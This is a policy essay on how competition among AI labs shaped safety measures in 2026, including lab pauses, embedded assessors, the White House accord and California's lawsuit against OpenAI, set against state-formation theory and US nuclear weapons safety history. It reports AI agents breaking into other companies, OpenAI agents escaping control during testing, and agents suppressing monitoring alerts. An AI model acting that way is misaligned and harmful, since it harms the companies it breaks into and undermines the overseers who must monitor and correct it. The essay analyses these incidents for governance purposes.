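### Slowing alone

By mid-August, people at the labs were also calling for the whole industry to slow down. Axios reported that all the frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic wrote, more specifically, that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. Employees' signatures don't commit a company to anything, though a chief executive would find it awkward to ignore a letter signed by senior staff.

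Anthropic says a company can pace itself by choosing safety over speed when they conflict, but argues that pacing the whole industry requires coordination between companies and governments. Its reasoning resembles its earlier argument that a lab that pauses alone lets less careful labs take the lead. Labs also can't easily see what their rivals are doing, so Anthropic wants a mechanism that outsiders can verify. It also wants the mechanism to be lawful, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

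Yet both labs had just slowed down without any agreement. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position by doing so, since Astra led Epoch AI's index later in the year, narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's experience is evidence against the claim that even a short pause would make a lab fall behind.

Part of the explanation may be that each lab paused at about the same time as its closest competitor, though nobody had arranged this. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks that same summer. A six-month pause by one lab while the other trained at full speed would be a much harder test.

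Labs also have a selfish reason to stop their agents from breaking into other companies, because break-ins expose them to lawsuits and lost customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm slows down even against a racing rival once the danger to its own profits is high enough. Labs would have less reason to pause alone over a danger that fell mainly on other people or took years to appear.

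Competition affected how the labs talked about the pauses. When OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training environments for several weeks. That pause had probably already begun when Anthropic made the claim about its guardrails.

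### One pledge, passed between rivals

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it, and that the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

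This looks like Anthropic's "race to the top" working as intended, since a lab made a demanding promise and its main competitor copied it within a day. Evaluators who do this work are now called embedded assessors.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. Within 17 days, a promise by two rivals had become part of a wider agreement. But OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", which is much looser than Altman's wording and could describe an ordinary audit.

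In October, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can see records from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says METR should have as much time as it considers necessary. These terms are generous, but they cover past incidents and don't give METR a standing role in future decisions.

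OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and correct its training. The terms for Apollo and Transluce can be compared with those of the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring:

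| | METR and Redwood, summer | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Question | Could agents get around OpenAI's monitoring? | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Do OpenAI's tests catch faults such as deception? |
| Access to staff | Some technical staff | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers who can explain the tests |
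| Publication | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI redacted | Two reports, with the right to explain how redactions affect the conclusions | A report on released models only, with the right to explain whether redactions mattered |

The new assessments are far larger than the summer review. The team of six announced in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) will provide 24 person-months of work. The summer review took two researchers three weeks, or about one and a half person-months. Both are long compared with the days or weeks that outside testers usually get before a release.

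Outside evaluators' publication rights have improved too. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the summer review METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo can now explain publicly what it couldn't assess and why. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

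Even so, the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which helps its independence, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public knows least about those models, and the break-ins took place during testing, before any release.

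Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow access. She said they couldn't see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management would have good reason to keep quiet, especially after the dismissals in October.

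OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The reply is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why the company promised something else two months earlier. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched assessors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the assessors needed to, given Altman's pledge. thezvi, who quoted him, objected that none of the four agreements includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

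METR's work is also narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour in a developer's models that it had proposed, and OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive". During the Hugging Face inquiry, the outside researchers had only six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes these limits well, although the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The title goes too far, since a company that only wanted praise would be unlikely to let Apollo publish a list of the questions it couldn't answer.

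It is more apt for Goodfire, which is closer to a contractor than an inspector. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may still make the models safer.

Competition therefore spread the pledge, and it also helps explain why OpenAI delivered less than it promised. CNA reported that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. In the summer review, OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Its new protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Some of these precautions are sensible, because the same few organisations work with several labs. But a competitor could gain more from hiring an assessor who understands a lab well, so fierce competition makes the most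 useful access the hardest to get.

### California sues

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about the incidents. No court has tested these claims.

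Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that he says puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. This is close to the erosion hypothesis, though a company can value growth without fearing a rival. If the case reaches trial, internal messages, which outsiders rarely see, might show whether managers mentioned competitors when deciding how to test their models.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Such an order would make careless testing expensive for OpenAI, much as an unplanned shutdown is for a reactor's owner. At present, the company whose systems the agents entered bears most of the cost of a break-in.

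OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it, including publishing technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He is right that the problem is not OpenAI's alone, and *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that Bonta said in September he was also examining Anthropic. But the incidents weren't equally serious. The state says hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together for about two and a half days, whereas Anthropic says each of its incidents involved one agent working alone.

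The suit could also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lab that looks for such problems and publishes them gives prosecutors material they wouldn't get from a competitor that investigates less. Courts could reduce this problem by treating labs that disclose more leniently. The state also objects that OpenAI withheld details, which suggests that partial disclosure won't satisfy it.

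California had financial reasons not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. By suing anyway, California made the threat of further legal action more believable to the other labs.

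### Why the labs acted

The break-ins best explain the first measures. OpenAI stopped many of its research runs immediately after the Hugging Face incident. Its disclosure of what happened led Anthropic to begin searching its own records, and Anthropic used the published details to build new tests for its models. Reactor operators learned from one another's accidents in much the same way, although they had a joint institute and the labs have only what each chooses to publish.

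OpenAI plays down the incident's influence. It told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But in its post that day, the company listed the incident as the first of two developments that had made the work more urgent. The second was evidence that Astra, a model that OpenAI says took no part in the Hugging Face attack, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development at that level until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a danger.

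So a published policy seems to have restrained OpenAI somewhat, even in a close race. Its effect is hard to judge because OpenAI applied the rule within weeks of a public disaster. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the restraint would last under commercial pressure. OpenAI paused again in September and shelved a release, which counts against that prediction, but both decisions followed new trouble with its agents or its tests. A costly delay when nothing had recently gone wrong would be a better test of the policy.

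Legal pressure came too late to cause the August pauses, although OpenAI may have expected something of the kind. California opened its investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The lawsuit didn't lead to the use of assessors either, since Transluce had published its agreement three days before it was filed. The accord had more influence on that decision. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, while thezvi wrote that nobody was forcing the company to do anything. Both overstate their case, because OpenAI had signed a voluntary agreement in front of the president, and breaking it would have been legal but embarrassing.

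The effect of the planned share listings is harder to judge. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had filed to do so. Investors dislike delays, but they also dislike lawsuits and break-ins, so a listing gives managers reasons both to hurry and to be careful. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, while another told reporters the warnings were credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Neither lab mentioned a listing in its main August post about the pauses.

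Concern for reputation fits the evidence better. Both labs published long accounts of their failures and repairs, which they probably would not have done without outside attention. But a lab gains more reputation from visible measures, such as a new group of assessors, than from the slow work of checking training environments. Anthropic had done much of that work in April, when the public knew nothing about it.

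Rivalry influenced which repairs spread and how far they went, but did little to start them. Altman matched Amodei's pledge in less than a day, but OpenAI took another nine weeks to announce its terms, which gave its assessors less than Altman had promised.

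## How commercial rivalry differs from military threat

Military and commercial rivalry punish different behavior and hurt different people, so the history of European states may be a poor guide to AI labs.

| | Military threat to early modern states | Commercial rivalry among AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| What the loser loses | Territory, and sometimes the throne or the whole state | Market share, and sometimes the company's independence |
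| Who bears the harm of failure | The ruler and his subjects | The lab if its model is weak; largely outsiders if the model is dangerous |
| How soon weakness shows | In the next war | Within weeks for a weak model; perhaps not for years if safety work is weak |
| Where money comes from | Taxpayers who bargain, or lenders | Investors and customers |
| What happens to people and knowledge | The winner takes the land and may install its own officials | Staff move to rivals, often before any defeat |
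| Whether a higher authority can set rules | None that could reliably enforce them | National governments and courts |

### How states and companies disappear

Losing a war could end a state, but weakness was only part of the reason states died. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a state is to die in a given year if it has lasted until then. It found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the land between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

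Fazal's result fits poorly with the last step of Tilly's theory, in which states that couldn't pay for armies lost out to those that could. Poland disappeared as a state in 1795 after its nobles had blocked tax reform, but it also lay between Prussia, Russia and Austria, so either its finances or its location could explain its end. Her finding doesn't refute Tilly, because she studied a later period than his theory mainly concerns, and border data for 1490 to 1790 show larger states taking land from smaller ones in war. But it is a reason not to assume that competition removes the badly run and spares the rest.

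Half the countries on an 1816 map of the world no longer exist, yet few have disappeared since 1945. In *State Death*, Fazal attributes this pattern largely to political geography and changing norms of conquest. Studies of this kind usually count only recognised states, but Kristian Skrede Gleditsch notes that a later book by Lemke adds contenders such as Somaliland, which control territory without recognition. A comparison of frontier developers has a similar gap because it leaves out start-ups that failed before anyone called them that.

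Companies fail for different reasons than states under military threat. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how a market selects among firms even when nobody in it knows what works. Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their motives, and a firm can profit by outperforming its actual competitors, even if they all perform badly. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might mistakenly credit their drivers with foresight.

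*One analogy can hide another* (2009) finds that Alchian's military work in systems analysis at the RAND Corporation convinced him of the importance of uncertainty. He thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of to careful people who gather facts.

Suppose ten AI labs run a long test before each release and ten skip it. Skipping the test doubles a lab's sales within three years but brings a 10% chance each year of an accident that ruins the company. After three years, about seven of the ten labs that skipped the test are still in business, each with twice the sales of any lab that ran it. After ten years, only three or four of those ten are left.

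The careful labs may drop the test sooner than that. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever the successful ones have in common, partly because a manager who follows custom has an excuse if things go wrong. In the third year, a lab that looked at what the market leaders have in common would find that they skip the test.

Even long survival can be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins. Each pair stops when its players are level again. If they toss once a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. A lab that has gone ten years without a disaster could also have been lucky.

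Selection can also favour careful labs. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, emphasise Alchian's idea that markets "adopt" the firms that best fit their environment, and governments can change that environment. If a regulator closed every lab that skipped a safety test, all the survivors would be careful, whatever their managers believed.

### Harm to strangers, and late discovery

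A ruler who neglected his tax office ran short of money for his own army, so he had a selfish reason to hire tax collectors, even though his subjects often suffered more from the neglect than he did. A lab has a similar reason to hire good engineers, but a weaker one to hire people who check whether its model could help somebody make a weapon, because most of the weapon's victims would be strangers.

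Labs also learn about a weak model much sooner than about weak safety work. A rival's next release can expose a weak model, while a poor pre-release test may have no visible effect for years. War also revealed weaknesses slowly and unreliably, but battles at least tested the armies that taxes paid for. A lab's sales figures barely reflect the quality of its safety work on weapons or sabotage.

### Investors in the place of foreign lenders

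In Queralt's study, governments that financed wars with foreign loans and then defaulted gained no lasting ability to tax. Investors' money may similarly let AI labs compete without building much administration, though the analogy is limited.

Foreign credit let a government buy guns without assessing taxes or bargaining with taxpayers. Similarly, a lab that depends on sales has to satisfy customers, some of whom will ask about its testing, but with enough money from investors it can train its next model without persuading any customers. It can also lose money for years without closing, so Alchian's test of survival, in which unprofitable firms disappear, doesn't apply during that time.

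The analogy is weaker for late 2026 than for 2023, because the labs now have many paying customers and large sales teams. Shareholders also have more control over a company than foreign lenders usually had over a government. They can replace directors, and a company listed on a stock market has to make disclosures. That control may not favour safety. Some of Anthropic's investors, for example, wanted its chief executive to say less about the dangers of AI. Investors also expect a return. Britain needed its excise to repay its lenders, and a lab under pressure to become profitable may likewise build the administration that its customers want.

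The most serious problem with the analogy is that taxpayers were the people the state governed and could mistreat, so their bargaining won protections for themselves. AI customers bargain over reliability, privacy and price, and they don't represent people who might die in an attack that a model made easier. A lab funded entirely by customers would probably build more administration than one funded by investors, but much of it would serve those customers, as the redirection hypothesis predicts.

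Researchers could test the useful part of the analogy by checking whether a lab's incident teams and review boards grow after it wins banks and hospitals as customers, and whether that growth slows after a large investment.

### Staff who change sides

After Prussia conquered Silesia, Prussian officials collected the taxes there. AI labs can lose people to a rival without being defeated, as OpenAI did when Anthropic's founders left.

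When an AI lab fails, its rivals can hire its evaluators, so less of its investment in them is wasted. But the possibility that rivals will hire them also gives each lab less reason to train evaluators. If training an evaluator costs $400,000 and her work is then worth $250,000 a year more than her salary, the lab recovers its money in about 19 months. If a competitor hires her after one year, the lab has lost $150,000 and the competitor gets a trained evaluator.

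Authority is harder to transfer than knowledge. A reviewer who could stop a launch at one lab has to win that power again at the next, and the records of past decisions stay at the old lab. Competition for staff may therefore spread testing methods through the industry but do little to spread the power to act on the results.

### Governments above the labs

Early modern rulers had no higher authority that could make them all disarm. AI labs are subject to governments, which can require outside safety evaluations, impose fines, and restrict a company's access to chips or electricity (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). Such rules could remove the disadvantage of being careful, since every lab would have to meet the same requirements.

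Singh and Reuel also describe the opposite possibility, in which a government that fears a rival state offers its own AI companies regulatory loopholes or shields them from antitrust law to speed them up. Their framework sorts the ways states and companies can help or hinder each other. It doesn't estimate how often governments choose each course, so it can't settle whether national rivalry makes regulators stricter or more lenient. The American nuclear weapons program has a long record of how a government acted when it was itself the competitor.

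### Nuclear weapons and the limits of military care

If military threat led countries to build safety as well as strength, the American nuclear arsenal should have been very safe, because the Soviet threat was extreme, money was plentiful, and an accident could have killed Americans.

For *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives for accidents and close calls. He found that bombers carrying nuclear weapons had got lost and flown into the Soviet warning net, and that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. An unstable pilot had deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's bombs.

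*The Limits of Safety* tests two theories against these events. High-reliability theorists, citing aircraft carrier operations, believe that good design and management can prevent serious accidents. Normal accident theorists believe that accidents in hazardous technologies are rare but inevitable. Sagan's evidence gave more support to normal accident theory. No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but that record is partly due to luck. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a single switch seems to have prevented a hydrogen bomb from exploding.

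The Cold War did produce real safeguards. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) begins with "separables", early weapons whose nuclear material was kept apart from the explosive until shortly before use. This gave strong protection against an accidental nuclear explosion, but preparing the weapon took time. Later designs sealed the parts together so that a weapon was always ready.

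Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, then had to find electrical protection. Their strong link is a tough switch that blocks power to the detonators until it receives a coded signal unlike anything a fire or lightning would produce. Their weak link is a part the weapon needs to explode, designed to fail early in a fire. In an accident, the weak link should disable the bomb before the heat can destroy the strong link.

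The official standards also improved. Before 1968, a typical requirement limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. If it meant per weapon, 10,000 weapons would have had about a 1% chance of at least one explosion. The 1968 standard was one in a billion over each weapon's life in normal conditions, or one in 100,000 for 10,000 weapons. If a weapon was in an accident, the standard allowed a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion.

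Accidents seem to have prompted these changes more than the Soviet Union did. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* in The American Scholar, describes an accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980. A repairman dropped a socket about 70 feet down a missile silo, and it bounced into the missile and pierced its skin. The leaking fuel later exploded, killing one man and throwing a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, which landed 200 yards away without detonating.

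Sagan credits Damascus and other incidents with improvements including strong and weak links. But according to Stevens's *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), Sandia had adopted that approach for all new weapons by about 1972, before Damascus, so the crashes of the 1960s deserve more of the credit. Stevens led much of the work he describes, so his history favours Sandia's side. The National Security Archive, which obtained the history from the government, quotes Schlosser's opinion that it is the best on the subject.

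### Why the older bombs waited

The armed forces were much slower to accept the safeguards in weapons they already had. Sandia's managers began pressing for changes to older weapons in 1974. Stevens reports that by March 1979 the Pentagon had accepted two refits, asked for more studies of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. The Pentagon would consider refits only if they didn't interfere with production of new weapons. Only three refit programmes went ahead, although early retirements and changes in deployment eventually achieved much of what Sandia wanted. Some missiles without modern safeguards stayed on alert bombers until 1990.

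Senior Air Force officers and civilians feared that safety devices would reduce readiness. They had some reason to, since a faulty safety mechanism in a 1960s submarine warhead had left the Navy with weapons that might not have worked. The head of the Pentagon's liaison committee on nuclear weapons also cut its safety staff from three officers to one in 1977 to save money.

Schlosser reports that Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead without the new devices, and no new weapon could enter the arsenal without his signature. He had no such power over weapons already in military hands. Because the Soviet threat was the same for new and old weapons, the authority to refuse seems to have mattered more than the level of threat.

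That authority depended on a civilian agency separate from the armed forces. In 1975 and 1976 the government considered moving the agency's weapons work to the Pentagon. According to Stevens, the most persuasive argument in the final report was that it was valuable to have two agencies judge safety and share responsibility for it.

Competition between American laboratories had a better result in one case. In 1977 Livermore, another weapons laboratory, blamed Sandia's safety system for the cost of a new bomb and complained that it was pricing weapons "out of the market". Later reviews attributed the cost to the bomb's many new technologies. Livermore also began to design its own safety devices. Reviewers judged an early approach weak because a single event could bypass it, but a later device used the same coded-signal principle as Sandia's system. In 1980 Livermore chose the later device as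 the main option for a cruise missile warhead. This resembles Red Queen learning, though critics objected that it also divided responsibility for safety.

The largest improvement in nuclear weapons safety may have come when the US Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Of the 32 most serious nuclear weapons accidents that the US military has acknowledged, 31 happened between 1950 and 1968. Other things changed in those years, but ending the flights removed the danger of a crash more surely than any device could.

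Adding more checks is less dependable. The American Scholar illustrates this with a 2007 flight in which a bomber carried six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. The pilots thought the missiles were conventional, because everyone assumed that someone else had checked. Three independent checks that each miss 1% of errors let through one error in a million. But if each checker trusts the others and looks only half the time, about 13% get through. Labs that stack one automated monitor on another could have the same problem.

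The history of nuclear weapons is evidence against the assumption that military threat improves safety in general. The threat produced weapons that were powerful, quick to use and hard for an enemy to destroy. Accidental explosions wouldn't decide a war, and the armed forces treated preventing them as less urgent, even though Americans would have been among the victims.

### Does the contest with China make the labs' rivalry military?

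Some writers think AI labs are no longer ordinary competitors, because the United States and China both see AI as a source of national power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, argued that year in *Situational Awareness* that the lead over China would be a matter of national survival. He predicted that by about 2028 the US government would start its own project to build superhuman AI.

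Davutoğlu is more cautious in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*. She points out that the United States hasn't nationalised its frontier labs, but that defence units experiment with their models, federal agencies want early access, and export controls on chips have drawn a national boundary around the industry. She concludes that the labs are becoming embedded in national security without being subordinate to it. She mostly describes general trends without dates or figures, so her examples show the direction of change better than its size.

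Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, applies state-formation theory to AI. He compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and concludes that the more sharply leaders perceive international competition in AI, the more they invest in the state's capacity. All four countries increased their capacity, however, so the study has no case in which rivalry failed to have this effect. Wang also measures capacity-building partly through official statements, which reflect leaders' perceptions of competition, so his measures of cause and effect probably overlap. Even if he is right, his finding is about governments, which can get better at funding data centres, for example, without any growth in labs' safety teams.

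In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. He still worried that countries would skimp on testing to field military AI before their rivals. His spending argument predates the boom that followed ChatGPT and needs updated figures, but his worry about testing fits the nuclear record well.

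Competition with China also does little to change the rivalry between American labs. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, OpenAI loses customers and perhaps staff, even though the United States is no worse off. The two companies still compete on price and guard their designs from each other. A government that treated AI development as a war effort would probably want them to pool their methods, as the nuclear laboratories partly did.

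The American government's known requests to the labs in 2026 were fairly modest. The order on early access to models and the White House accord were both voluntary. They gave labs a reason to keep some safety administration, but neither gave officials the power to stop a release.

American policy also affected who could test the models, since Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly lost early access to some of them so that American authorities could test them first. Such an arrangement can improve the government's knowledge while removing an experienced outside tester. Davutoğlu warns that security work tends to bring classified evaluations and less transparency. During the Cold War, secrecy kept many accident reports even from the engineers who designed the weapons.

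Officials have a clearer interest in protecting models from foreign spies, and government partners helped draft the strictest security standard for labs. This fits the history of nuclear weapons, in which protection against an enemy came more easily than protection against accidents. If the US government took control of frontier AI, safety would depend heavily on whether an agency outside the military could refuse to approve a model, including one already in use.
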